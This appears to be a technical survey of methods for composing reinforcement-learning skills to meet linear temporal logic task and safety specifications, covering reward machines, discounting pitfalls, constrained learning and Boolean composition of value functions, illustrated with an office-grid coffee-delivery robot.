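# Composing learned skills to satisfy temporal-logic task and safety specifications

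## Background: tasks, hazards and temporal logic

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, acting in an environment and adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical rewards. Training from scratch for every new task is slow, so researchers look for ways to combine skills the agent has already learned, such as reaching a room or picking up an object. The new task then needs a precise description, and one widely used language for this is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to verify programs. An LTL formula can state what the agent must achieve, in what order, and what it must never do.

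The usual alternative to a formula is to write a reward function by hand, which is difficult. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a household robot that has to pick up dirty laundry. The environment provides no rewards for this, so somebody has to program them, and the robot also has to know which parts of the past to remember. A formula defines both the rewards and what the robot must remember. As *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) points out, an engineer can also check a finished policy against the formula independently of how the policy was trained.

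### The environment, the agent and its skills

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. That distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to each transition.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives distant rewards less weight. In *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return from every state.

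Many algorithms find a policy by learning a value function, an estimate of the expected return from a given state and first action. The policy chooses the action with the highest estimate in each state. A skill is a policy, or a value function that yields one, that the agent has learned for a subtask and keeps for reuse.

### The office

The most common example in this literature is an office laid out as a grid. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that is 12 cells wide and 9 high. A robot observes its own position and moves up, down, left or right; if it walks into a wall, it stays where it is. One cell holds a coffee machine, another is the office, and a few hold decorations, which break if the robot steps on them. The task is to fetch coffee and bring it to the office without stepping on a decoration.

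The MDP's states are just pairs of coordinates, so none of these words appear in it. We connect the words to states with propositions, which are statements about the current state that are either true or false. Three are enough here: *coffee* (the robot is at the coffee machine), *office* and *decoration*. The labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. No cell has more than one mark, so only four labels occur: {coffee}, {office}, {decoration} and the empty set. On a real robot, the labelling function would be a sensor or a trained classifier and would sometimes be wrong, but for now we assume it is always correct.

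### Writing the task as a formula

A run of the robot produces a sequence of states, and the labelling function turns this into a sequence of labels, called a trace. LTL formulas are true or false of traces. They use the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), together with four temporal operators. At step i of a trace:

- X p ("next") is true if p is true at step i + 1.
- p U q ("until") is true if q is true at some step j, with j equal to i or later, and p is true at every step from i up to but not including j.
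- F p ("eventually") is true if p is true at step i or some later step.
- G p ("always") is true if p is true at step i and every later step.

The only basic temporal operators are "next" and "until". F p abbreviates "true U p", and G p abbreviates ¬F ¬p. "Until" requires its second part to happen, so ¬decoration U office is false of a run that avoids every decoration but never reaches the office.

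Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, write the coffee task as

F(coffee ∧ X F office) ∧ G ¬decoration.

The left half, the "eventually" part, requires the robot to be at the coffee machine at some point and, from the next step on, to eventually reach the office. The X means the office visit must come strictly after the coffee, though this makes no difference in this grid because the coffee machine and the office are different cells. The right half is the avoidance clause.

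### What a finite run can settle

Watching the robot for a finite time can show that the "eventually" part is true, but not that it is false. Once the robot has fetched the coffee and reached the office, nothing that happens later can undo this, and until then it might still deliver. The avoidance clause can be shown to be false but not true. One step onto a decoration violates it permanently, but even after a thousand clean steps the robot might still step on one.

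*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines safe and co-safe formulas using finite prefixes. A bad prefix for a formula is a finite trace whose every infinite continuation violates the formula, and a good prefix is one whose every infinite continuation satisfies it. A formula is safe if every infinite trace that violates it has a bad prefix, and co-safe if every infinite trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. So G ¬decoration is safe and F(coffee ∧ X F office) is co-safe, but their conjunction is neither. A robot that wanders forever without fetching coffee or breaking anything violates the conjunction, but its trace has no bad prefix because it could always still fetch and deliver the coffee. A robot that delivers the coffee and never breaks anything satisfies the conjunction, but its trace has no good prefix because it could always break something later.

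There is a simple way out, which is to limit how long the avoidance clause applies. In their 2018 paper Toro Icarte and colleagues note that "never q" is not co-safe but "not q until p" is. For the office this gives

¬decoration U (coffee ∧ X(¬decoration U office)),

which is co-safe: the robot must break nothing until it has delivered, and afterwards anything goes. That is a weaker demand than the original, and it is easy to miss the switch. The reward machine for this task in *Reward Machines*, a finite-state machine that issues the agent's rewards, stops as soon as the robot delivers or breaks something, so it too enforces only "no decoration until delivered". If the robot switches off in the office, nobody will notice the difference. If it goes back for a second cup, the difference is whatever stands on the way back.

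A third option is to keep the formula and change what counts as a trace. Finite-trace LTL (LTLf) has the same syntax as LTL but evaluates formulas on sequences that end. In De Giacomo and Vardi's definition, from *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, "always" means up to the last step and "eventually" means no later than the last step. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) uses LTLf because its training episodes stop at a fixed horizon. Every formula, including the full coffee formula, is then either true or false when the episode ends, but that verdict applies only to that episode.

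Some formulas also become weaker on finite traces. On an infinite run, G F A (with A a proposition for being in room A) means that the robot keeps returning to room A forever, as a patrol should. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace the same formula only requires the robot to be in room A at the last step. Tasks such as patrolling, where no finite stretch of behaviour can show whether the task is satisfied or violated, therefore need formulas about infinite runs, and such formulas put hard limits on what a learner can guarantee.

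### From formula to automaton

An agent partway through a task needs to know how much of the task is left, and it cannot work this out from its position alone. Parac and colleagues trace a short run in which the robot starts at cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back to (4, 6), and then goes down twice to the office at (4, 4). At (4, 6), the robot should go left if it has not yet visited the coffee machine and down if it has.

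A finite automaton provides the missing memory. It has a finite set of states, including one initial state and some accepting states, and a transition function that maps the current state and label to the next state. For a formula this small, one can build the automaton by hand using progression, which Toro Icarte and colleagues use in the 2018 paper. Progression rewrites the formula after each label, leaving only the part still to be satisfied.

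Take the full coffee formula. An empty label changes nothing. After {coffee}, the "eventually" part shrinks to F office. (Strictly, the rule yields "F office, or else the original part", but the original part implies F office, so it drops out.) After a later {office}, F office becomes true and disappears, leaving G ¬decoration. After {decoration}, at any stage, the whole formula becomes false. Only four different formulas can turn up, so the automaton has four states:

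| State | What remains | empty label | coffee | office | decoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0, initial | the whole formula | q0 | q1 | q0 | failure |
| q1, has coffee | F office ∧ G ¬decoration | q1 | q1 | q2 | failure |
| q2, accepting | G ¬decoration | q2 | q2 | q2 | failure |
| failure | false | failure | failure | failure | failure |

On the short run above, the labels are empty, coffee, empty, empty, office, and the automaton passes through q0, q1, q1, q1 and q2. If the episode ends there, the run is a success. Parac and colleagues call a trace that ends in the accepting state a goal trace and one that ends in the failure state a dead-end trace. Any other trace is incomplete, such as one that times out in q1 with the coffee still in hand. Such a run counts as a violation under finite-trace LTL but is undecided under the infinite-run reading, so a reported success rate depends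 partly on which reading is used.

The weaker, co-safe version of the task changes one cell of the table, so that a decoration in q2 leads back to q2. The accepting state is then absorbing, meaning no label leads out of it. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) uses this form for co-safe formulas in general.

A Büchi automaton has the same components but reads infinite traces, and it accepts a trace if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. It can therefore check tasks that have no last step. Read as a Büchi automaton, the table above decides the full coffee formula on infinite traces, and other tables decide patrols such as G F A.

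Pairing the robot's position with the automaton's state gives a larger MDP, called the product MDP. In it, the two visits to (4, 6) are different states, (4, 6) with q0 and (4, 6) with q1, so an ordinary policy can choose a different action in each.

### Satisfaction probability

In the grid of Parac and colleagues, every move has its intended result, so a deterministic policy produces a single run, which either satisfies the formula or does not. On a real floor, a move may not take the robot to the intended place. In such a stochastic environment, a policy produces many possible runs. The probability that a run starts with a given sequence of states and actions is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities along that sequence. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines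 the satisfaction probability of a formula as the total probability of the runs whose traces make the formula true.

Suppose one cell on the robot's route is slippery and lies next to a decoration. Each attempt to leave the cell succeeds with probability 0.90, keeps the robot in place with probability 0.08, and sends it onto the decoration with probability 0.02. The robot keeps trying until it either succeeds or lands on the decoration, so it succeeds with probability 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.02), or about 0.978. If the rest of the route is free of risk and the robot crosses the slippery cell once, the satisfaction probability of "no decoration until delivered" is also about 0.978.

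The probability of satisfying the full formula, with "always", depends on what the robot does next. If it stays in the office forever, the probability is still 0.978. If it keeps fetching coffee through the same cell, the probability that it makes fifty crossings without breaking anything is about one in three, and the probability that it never breaks anything is zero. The policy for each trip is the same in both cases.

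With a discount factor γ below 1, the return that an agent maximises is not the satisfaction probability. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that discounting multiplies the credit for a success after T steps by γᵀ. If γ is 0.99 and the task takes 100 steps, a policy that never fails has a value of about 0.37. The value is a lower bound on the probability of success, but on long tasks it can be far below that probability.

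### Reach-avoid tasks

Most methods that combine skills split a formula into reach-avoid tasks, each consisting of a target set and an unsafe set of states. Pan and colleagues count a run as successful if it enters the target set after finitely many steps and no state up to that moment lies in the unsafe set. The "until delivered" version of the coffee task is two reach-avoid tasks in a row, first reaching the coffee machine and then reaching the office, while avoiding the decorations in both.

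In a stochastic environment, a policy is usually required to succeed with at least some probability p, as in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022). The same kind of threshold can apply to any LTL formula. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a policy to satisfy its formula with probability at least p.

A single threshold does not distinguish runs that fail by entering the unsafe set from runs that fail by never reaching the target, although the first kind of failure may be worse. In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) maximise the probability of reaching the target before the unsafe set, subject to a cap on the probability of ever entering the unsafe set.

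Their smallest example shows that a rule that depends only on the current state may have no good way to respect a limit on hazards, because the limit applies to whole runs. An agent can wait, which is safe, or gamble. A gamble usually changes nothing, but an agent that keeps gambling eventually enters either the unsafe set, with probability 10%, or the target. The cap on entering the unsafe set is 9%. If the agent uses the same action probabilities at every step, any nonzero chance of gambling breaks the cap, because the agent will eventually gamble enough times to enter one of the two sets. It must therefore always wait, and it never reaches the target. Suppose instead that it tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, and keeps gambling with probability 0.9 or always waits otherwise. It then enters the unsafe set 9% of the time, which is within the cap, and reaches the target 81% of the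 time.

### What follows for the combination

Suppose the robot has one skill that fetches coffee and another that delivers it, and that each succeeded in 95 of 100 trials. These rates alone don't determine how often the robot will complete the whole task. Their product, about 90%, could be wrong if the delivery trials all started from a convenient cell in the corridor but the first skill leaves the robot somewhere else. It could also be wrong if the fetching trials counted any arrival at the coffee machine as a success, even when the robot broke decorations.

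Existing results do not remove this worry. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that their combined skills complete the task and respect its constraints, but they assume a deterministic environment in which the agent can bring about every relevant combination of propositions from every state. When they used imperfect skills learned from images, performance was close to optimal on average, but on harder tasks the skills' errors compounded and the agent sometimes failed. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* that earlier methods of this kind give no formal guarantee, because rewards often only approximate the formula and learning algorithms may not find the best policy in continuous state spaces.

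If each skill is known to be good, or safe, to some degree, what can we conclude about their combination, and under which assumptions about the environment, the labels and the states in which one skill ends and the next begins?

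## Reward machines: turning a formula into states and rewards

The automaton for the coffee task tracks the robot's progress but gives a learning algorithm nothing to maximise. A reward machine also outputs a reward each time it reads a label, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train on tasks that need memory. However, in a stochastic environment, the policy with the highest return is often not the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

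### The machine for the coffee task

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ is the initial one.
- F is a set of terminal states, in which the task ends.
- δᵤ, the transition function, maps a state and a label to the next state.
- δᵣ is the reward function.

In the general version, δᵣ gives each machine state its own reward function over environment transitions, so a robot can also pay for the force it applies to its joints. In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ just gives a number for each state and label. The coffee task needs only a simple one. Each cell below shows the next state and the reward:

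| State | empty label | coffee | office | decoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0, no coffee | u0, 0 | u1, 0 | u0, 0 | broken, 0 |
| u1, has coffee | u1, 0 | u1, 0 | delivered, 1 | broken, 0 |

"Delivered" and "broken" are both terminal, so this is the weaker, co-safe version of the task. Parac and colleagues define accepting and rejecting states separately, but the definition above puts both in F, and only the reward distinguishes them.

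A reward machine can express any reward that depends on the history only through finitely many regular expressions. This covers loops and alternatives, and *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) notes that it also covers LTL over finite traces. It does not cover tasks that require unbounded counting, such as "return as many cups as you took". *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack to provide the memory such tasks need. Full LTL over infinite runs cannot, in general, be translated exactly into rewards.

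A reward machine can also be more restrictive than the task. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that can build a bridge from wood and iron or from wood and grass. If the designer derives the machine from the iron plan alone, the best policy for the machine may be a poor one for the task, because grass may be closer. They instead build the machine from all partial-order plans and prove that the optimal return is at least as high as with any single plan. However, the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of planning actions.

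### Why the reward needs the machine's state

The step down from (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4) earns 1 if the robot has coffee and 0 if it doesn't. The environment's state, the action and the next state are the same in both cases, so no function of these three can give the right reward, which means the reward is not Markov in the environment alone.

The product MDP fixes this by pairing the environment's state s with the machine's state u. Under action a, the probability of moving from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ is p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the state δᵤ gives for u and the new label, and zero otherwise. The office grid has 108 cells and the machine has two non-terminal states, which makes 216 pairs. Stepping down earns 1 from ⟨(4, 5), u1⟩ and 0 from ⟨(4, 5), u0⟩. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that every policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original environment with the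 machine attached.

The simplest way to learn is then to run ordinary Q-learning on the pairs. The agent keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from each pair and action, and after each step moves it towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With a table of estimates, this converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair. It is slow, though, because each step updates the estimate for only the current machine state. A robot that enters the office without coffee learns that the office is a bad place to look for coffee, but learns nothing about the value of going there with coffee.

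### Learning about every stage from one step

Toro Icarte and colleagues' first improvement, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), gets more out of the same step. The agent knows the machine, so it can work out what the step would have earned in every other machine state. After each action, CRM therefore:

1. observes the environment's transition and its label;
2. computes the next machine state and the reward for every machine state in U, not just the current one;
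3. updates the estimates with all of these experiences.

Suppose the robot steps down from (4, 5) into the office without coffee. In u0, this step earns reward 0 and the machine stays in u0. The same step in u1 would have earned reward 1 and ended the task, and the robot learns from this case too. If the estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the value of stepping down from (4, 5) *with* coffee rises to 0.5, although the robot has never carried coffee. This estimate can help it reach the office once it finds the coffee machine.

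CRM with tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy because the machine's state doesn't affect how the environment moves, so each invented experience follows the true transition probabilities. This assumption would fail if a full cup made the robot slip more often and the environment's state didn't record the cup. Steps taken without coffee would then be misleading samples for u1. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) deals with environments whose dynamics change from one phase to another. In these environments, a counterfactual update is valid only across automaton states that share the same dynamics, and a wrong guess about the phase spreads one bad sample to all of that phase's states. The method leaves such updates off by default.

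### One skill per transition

The second method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), comes closer to learning a library of separate skills. It trains one option for each transition between machine states. An option is a policy with a set of states where it may start and a rule for when it stops. For the coffee task, one option takes the machine from u0 to u1 and another takes it from u1 to "delivered". Each option receives a bonus for causing its own transition and, optionally, a penalty for causing a different one. A higher-level policy learns which option to start each time the machine changes state. As in CRM, every step trains all the options at once.

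Each option learns to maximise only its own bonus, regardless of what comes next. Suppose there are two coffee machines, one 3 steps away and then 12 steps from the office, the other 5 steps away and then 4 from the office. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 is worth 0.73 at the near machine and 0.59 at the far one, so the option learns to go to the near one. Over the whole task, however, the near machine gives a return of 0.9¹⁵, about 0.21, and the far one 0.9⁹, about 0.39. The higher-level policy can't correct this because both machines cause the same transition, so it has only one coffee-fetching option.

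HRM may therefore converge to a plan that is best at each stage but not overall, even in the tabular case with unlimited experience. Giving each coffee machine its own state in U would fix this example, but not the general problem that the state in which one option stops affects how hard the next option's task is. With hazards, the result may be worse than a few extra steps, because the nearest coffee machine might be the one with decorations all around the way out.

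### Reward shaping

The coffee task gives no reward until the end. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The standard method is to choose a function Φ, called a potential, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ automatically. They treat a simple reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose the label, find the value v of each machine state, and set Φ = −v.

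With γ = 0.9, v is 1 in u1 and 0.9 in u0, and terminal states have potential zero. Each step spent in u0 then earns an extra 0.09 and each step in u1 an extra 0.1, so the robot has a reason to fetch the coffee. Breaking a decoration also now earns 0.9 in u0 and 1.0 in u1, but this doesn't change the optimum because shaping raises the return of every policy from the start by the same 0.9. For example, a robot that stays in u0 forever collects 0.09 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting. The invariance result requires all terminal states to have the same potential, so "broken" can't have a worse one than "delivered".

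With tabular Q-values, Q-learning on the product and CRM are both guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy, with or without shaping, but HRM has no such guarantee. The convergence proof for Q-learning no longer applies once a neural network replaces the table.

### What the experiments found

In the office, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained agents on four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations, each without breaking a decoration. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally and far outperformed plain Q-learning. HRM learned faster at first but levelled off below the optimum. The ranking was similar on ten crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, where the gap to plain Q-learning was much larger. On these grids, shaping helped CRM and Q-learning but not HRM.

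The continuous experiments used a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. The first task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. CRM averaged about 9 laps and HRM about 6, because HRM ran at full speed into each turning point and overshot, while CRM learned to brake first. The baseline without either method was still no better than random after 30 million steps. The second task was to run straight through a chain of checkpoints, where finishing each stage as fast as possible has almost no effect on later stages. HRM did better on this task, finishing in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and needed 120 in some runs. Shaping did not help in the continuous domains.

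The extra updates increase computing time. On the single office task, the average runtime was 2.5 seconds for plain Q-learning, 11.9 for CRM and 16.1 for HRM. On ten tasks in a continuous world of moving balls, it was 3.1, 23.4 and 37.1 hours, respectively.

For the grids and the moving balls, Toro Icarte and colleagues report average reward per step, normalised by that of the best policy. They prefer it to discounted return because, when the best policy takes 100 steps, a policy that takes 104 scores 0.96 whatever the discount, whereas its normalised discounted return is 0.66 at γ = 0.9 and 0.41 at γ = 0.8. Average reward is a sensible measure of speed, but a low score could result from either slow deliveries or broken decorations.

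### Does the highest return mean the highest chance of success?

Suppose the robot can deliver its coffee by two routes. The short one takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot hits a decoration. The long one takes 50 steps and always succeeds. Counting a success after T steps as γᵀ, the returns are:

| Discount γ | short route, 90% safe | long route, always safe |
|---|---|---|
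| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 0.9974 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

At a discount of 0.99, the agent takes the short, risky route. The preference reverses only when γ⁴⁰ exceeds 0.9, which requires a discount above about 0.9974. CRM's convergence theorem doesn't prevent this, because CRM converges to the optimal policy, which here is the risky one. At 0.99, the agent would still prefer the short route if it failed almost a third of the time. At 0.9, the value used in the office experiments, the agent would prefer that route even if it succeeded only 1.5% of the time. The office grid is deterministic, so those experiments could not expose the problem.

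One remedy is a discount closer to 1. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) proves that, for a suitably defined return, the expected return approaches the satisfaction probability as γ goes to 1. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that, under an assumption about the product MDP, there is a discount and a bound on the rewards for which the return-maximising policy also maximises the satisfaction probability. But the right discount depends on facts the agent doesn't know when training starts, such as how often the short route fails. If it failed 1% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would rise from 0.9974 to about 0.99975.

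Without discounting, the return for the coffee machine would equal the probability of delivering without breaking anything, but a robot that can always deliver later would have no reason to deliver now. Sharpless and colleagues (2026) show this in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* with a two-state example. The task is to reach state 1 eventually, and the agent can move there from state 0 at any step. Staying in state 0 for one more step has the same value as moving, 1, so even with a correct value function, a policy that picks any action with the highest value may stay there forever. They fix this by looking for the policy that gets the best achievable result in the shortest time.

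On tasks that loop forever, a higher discount factor can make the choice worse. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example with two actions. Action A always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise to permanent failure. If each visit gives a reward of 1, α is 0.9 and γ is 0.99, then A has a value of about 50 and B has a value of 90. B has the higher value whenever α exceeds 1/(1 + γ), a threshold that falls towards one half as γ rises.

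Voloshin and colleagues propose eventual discounting, which applies γ only on visits to accepting states. A is then worth 100 and B 90. The coffee routes are also ranked correctly if the agent stays in the accepting state after delivery and keeps earning 1: the long route is worth 100 and the short one 90, whatever their lengths. Their theorem limits the loss in satisfaction probability to 2 log(1/γ) times the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that eventually fail. For "no decoration until delivered", failing runs never reach the accepting state, so the loss is zero.

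For the full "always" formula, the bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the worst policy spends an average of 1,000 steps in the accepting state before it breaks something. At γ = 0.99 the bound is about 20, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 requires a discount factor of 0.99995. Time before the first accepting visit also carries no penalty, so delivering now and delivering later are tied again.

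### Taking the avoidance clause out of the reward

The reward machine for the coffee task gives 0 both for breaking a decoration and for never finishing, so return would not distinguish these two failures even if it matched satisfaction probability perfectly. At equal speed, a policy that delivers 61% of the time and otherwise breaks something earns a higher return than one that delivers 60% of the time and otherwise stands in the corridor without causing damage.

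The designer could put a penalty on the "broken" transitions. With γ = 0.99 and the hazard at step 10 of the short route, a penalty above about 2.3 makes the robot take the long route. But if the short route is the only one, a penalty above 9 makes it better never to set out. So the designer has to know which routes are available to choose the penalty, and writing a formula was largely meant to avoid that sort of reward design.

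*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) makes the clause a constraint instead. For each automaton state, the method collects the labels that lead to unrecoverable failure. It then learns a second value function that estimates the lowest safety score the agent will get from now on, where a negative score means a violation. The agent takes the most rewarding action among those whose estimate is above a limit, normally zero.

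On the task "reach a goal and never enter this region", their simulated point-mass robot succeeded in 100% of runs, against 3.8% for CRM with reward shaping. The low score is weaker evidence against reward machines than it looks, because the same baseline scored 0% on reaching two goals in order with no region to avoid, so it was mostly failing to reach goals at all. It also used shaping, which Toro Icarte and colleagues had already found unhelpful in continuous domains. The Logical Options Framework, which trains one skill per subgoal with a penalty of 1,000 for every unsafe step, is a more informative comparison. It reached the two goals in order in 98.8% of runs but succeeded in 0% on the task with the forbidden region.

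Manganaris and colleagues prove convergence for finite MDPs and add that the final policy will, if possible, never violate the clause. In a stochastic environment, the constraint is weaker than that because it limits an expected score. If safe runs score +1 and violating runs −1, the short coffee route has an expected lowest score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This is above zero, so the constraint allows the route despite its risk. The designer would have to raise the limit to 0.8 to rule it out.

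*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) constrains the probability of a violation directly. It tracks the safety clause with its own automaton and trains two policies, one for the task and a backup trained only to avoid violations. The backup learns with eventual discounting, so a violation carries the same penalty whenever it happens. Before each action of the task policy, the agent checks how likely a violation would be if it took that action and then followed the backup. If the risk exceeds that step's budget, the backup acts instead. With a total budget of 5% and episodes of 50 steps, each step gets 0.1%. A step with a 10% chance of hitting a decoration is far over that, so the robot stops short of the decoration.

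The total violation probability then stays within the budget, provided that the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state and the agent computes the risks correctly. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, this bound holds from the first training episode. If it has to learn them, the guarantee is only statistical, and if it learns the risks directly without a model, the only guarantee is convergence. The scheme does not guarantee that the agent will complete its task of delivering the coffee.

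### Reusing what the agent has learned

After training, CRM's values for u1 amount to a skill for reaching the office without stepping on a decoration. A new reward machine with a similar stage could use this skill, but CRM has no way to detect the similarity. Toro Icarte and colleagues left open how a policy could generalise to machines it has not trained on.

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward machine, the code for its labelling function and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". The policy receives a numerical encoding of the instruction instead of the state's name, so the agent can reuse what it learned in one stage in others with similar instructions. After training on two tasks, the agent completed a third, made of familiar stages, without further training. This result comes from one family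 of grid worlds, and the paper gives no bound on how often such transfer succeeds or how much harm the agent can do when transfer fails.

Li and colleagues reuse value functions instead. From a set of labelled trajectories, their agent learns the labelling function and a small collection of value functions, which it combines to estimate the optimal values for any new reward machine. It uses these estimates only to shape the rewards and still has to train a policy for each new task.

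## Combining value functions with and, or and not

Li and colleagues' agent combines value functions only to guide further training. Under stricter assumptions about the environment, an agent can act directly on the combination without further training. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to do this for tasks joined by "and", "or" and "not". Their tasks have a single stage, in which the agent must end in one of a set of goal states. Skill machines, the subject of the next section, apply the same rules at each stage of a longer task.

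### A value for every goal

Their first environment is a grid of four rooms with a goal at the centre of each. The agent can move in four directions or stay, and an episode ends when it chooses to stay at a goal. The reward is −0.1 for each step and 2 for a wanted goal. Suppose it is −0.1 for an unwanted goal. The agent learns two tasks, *top* (end in either top room) and *left* (end in either left room), and we then ask for "top and left".

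Ordinary value functions do not contain enough information to combine *top* and *left* with "and". Suppose the robot starts in the bottom-right room, 6 steps from the top-right goal, 7 from the bottom-left and 12 from the top-left. The value of *top* is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, from the top-right goal, and the value of *left* is 1.3, from the bottom-left goal. Neither value contains any information about the top-left goal, the only one that satisfies both tasks.

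The agent therefore learns a separate value for each goal. A world value function Q(s, g, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then heading for goal g. If the episode ends at any goal other than g, the agent receives a large penalty instead of the usual reward. (The 2020 paper calls this an extended value function. Later work by the same team, such as *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the newer name.)

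The penalty must be large enough that a short path to the wrong goal never yields a higher return than a long path to g. It is defined as at least the product of the gap between the highest and lowest rewards and the longest expected travel time between any two states. To carry out a task, the agent picks the action with the highest value across all goals. Taking this maximum also recovers the ordinary value function.

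### The rules, and why they are exact

For every state, goal and action, the rules are:

- "A or B" has the larger of the two values, max(Q_A, Q_B).
- "A and B" has the smaller, min(Q_A, Q_B).
- "Not A" has the value Q_upper + Q_lower − Q_A, where Q_upper belongs to the task that wants every goal and Q_lower to the task that wants none.

For the robot in the bottom-right room, they give:

| Goal | steps away | top | left | top or left | top and left | not top |
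|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top-left | 12 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.8** | −1.3 |
| top-right | 6 | **1.4** | −0.7 | **1.4** | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| bottom-left | 7 | −0.8 | **1.3** | 1.3 | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| bottom-right | 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | **1.7** |

The robot heads for the goal with the highest value in the column, and it is the right one every time.

The proof assumes that all tasks share the same states, actions and transitions, that transitions are deterministic, and that tasks differ only in their rewards at the goals. The wrong-goal penalty then makes the best route to g the same in every task, and the robot is certain to arrive. Each entry in the table is therefore the reward collected along a shared route plus a terminal reward. For the top-left goal, the "or" rule gives max(−1.2 + r_A, −1.2 + r_B), which equals −1.2 + max(r_A, r_B), the value of a task whose terminal reward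 is the larger of the two. The same argument works for "and". For "not", the route reward appears twice with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so one copy remains, and the terminal reward becomes 2 − 0.1 − r, which swaps wanted and unwanted goals.

"Not" applies only to where the run ends, so a robot doing "not top" may walk through a top room on its way. The avoidance clause of the coffee task restricts every step, so these rules can't express it unless the state also records whether the robot has broken anything.

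### What the algebra amounts to

With K suitably chosen base tasks, the rules can produce 2^(2^K) different tasks, so *top* and *left* are enough for 16, one for each subset of the four goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that, when terminal rewards take only two values, composing tasks amounts to choosing a subset of goals. For each goal, a task's values are identical to those in Q_upper if the goal is in its subset and to those in Q_lower otherwise. In the table, for example, every entry in the top-left row is either 0.8 or −1.3.

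The agent can therefore use set operations to find which goals satisfy a Boolean expression, then copy each goal's values from Q_upper or Q_lower accordingly. It needs only these two world value functions, regardless of the number of goals. With 16 goals, the original method trains six value functions, including these two and one for each of four base tasks. In a video game where the agent collects coloured shapes, both methods reached a similar final return, but the original needed more training in total.

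In effect, the agent has learned how to reach each goal, and a Boolean expression selects the goals that count. This makes the method's reliability easier to judge. If the agent can reach every goal with certainty, it only needs to select among them. If it can't, the route to one goal may end somewhere else, and whether that matters depends on which other goals the task accepts.

### Experiments outside the assumptions

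Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested how much the assumptions matter in practice. In the four rooms, they added rewards for getting close to goals, let tasks have different terminal states, and made the agent sometimes slip in a random direction. They ran all 16 tasks for 100,000 episodes. For most tasks, policies were optimal or very close to it with the relaxed rewards and terminal states, and the composed policies stayed close to optimal when the agent slipped. In the video game, where the agent sees only an 84 × 84 image, they trained it to collect blue objects and to collect squares. It could then collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both, without more training.

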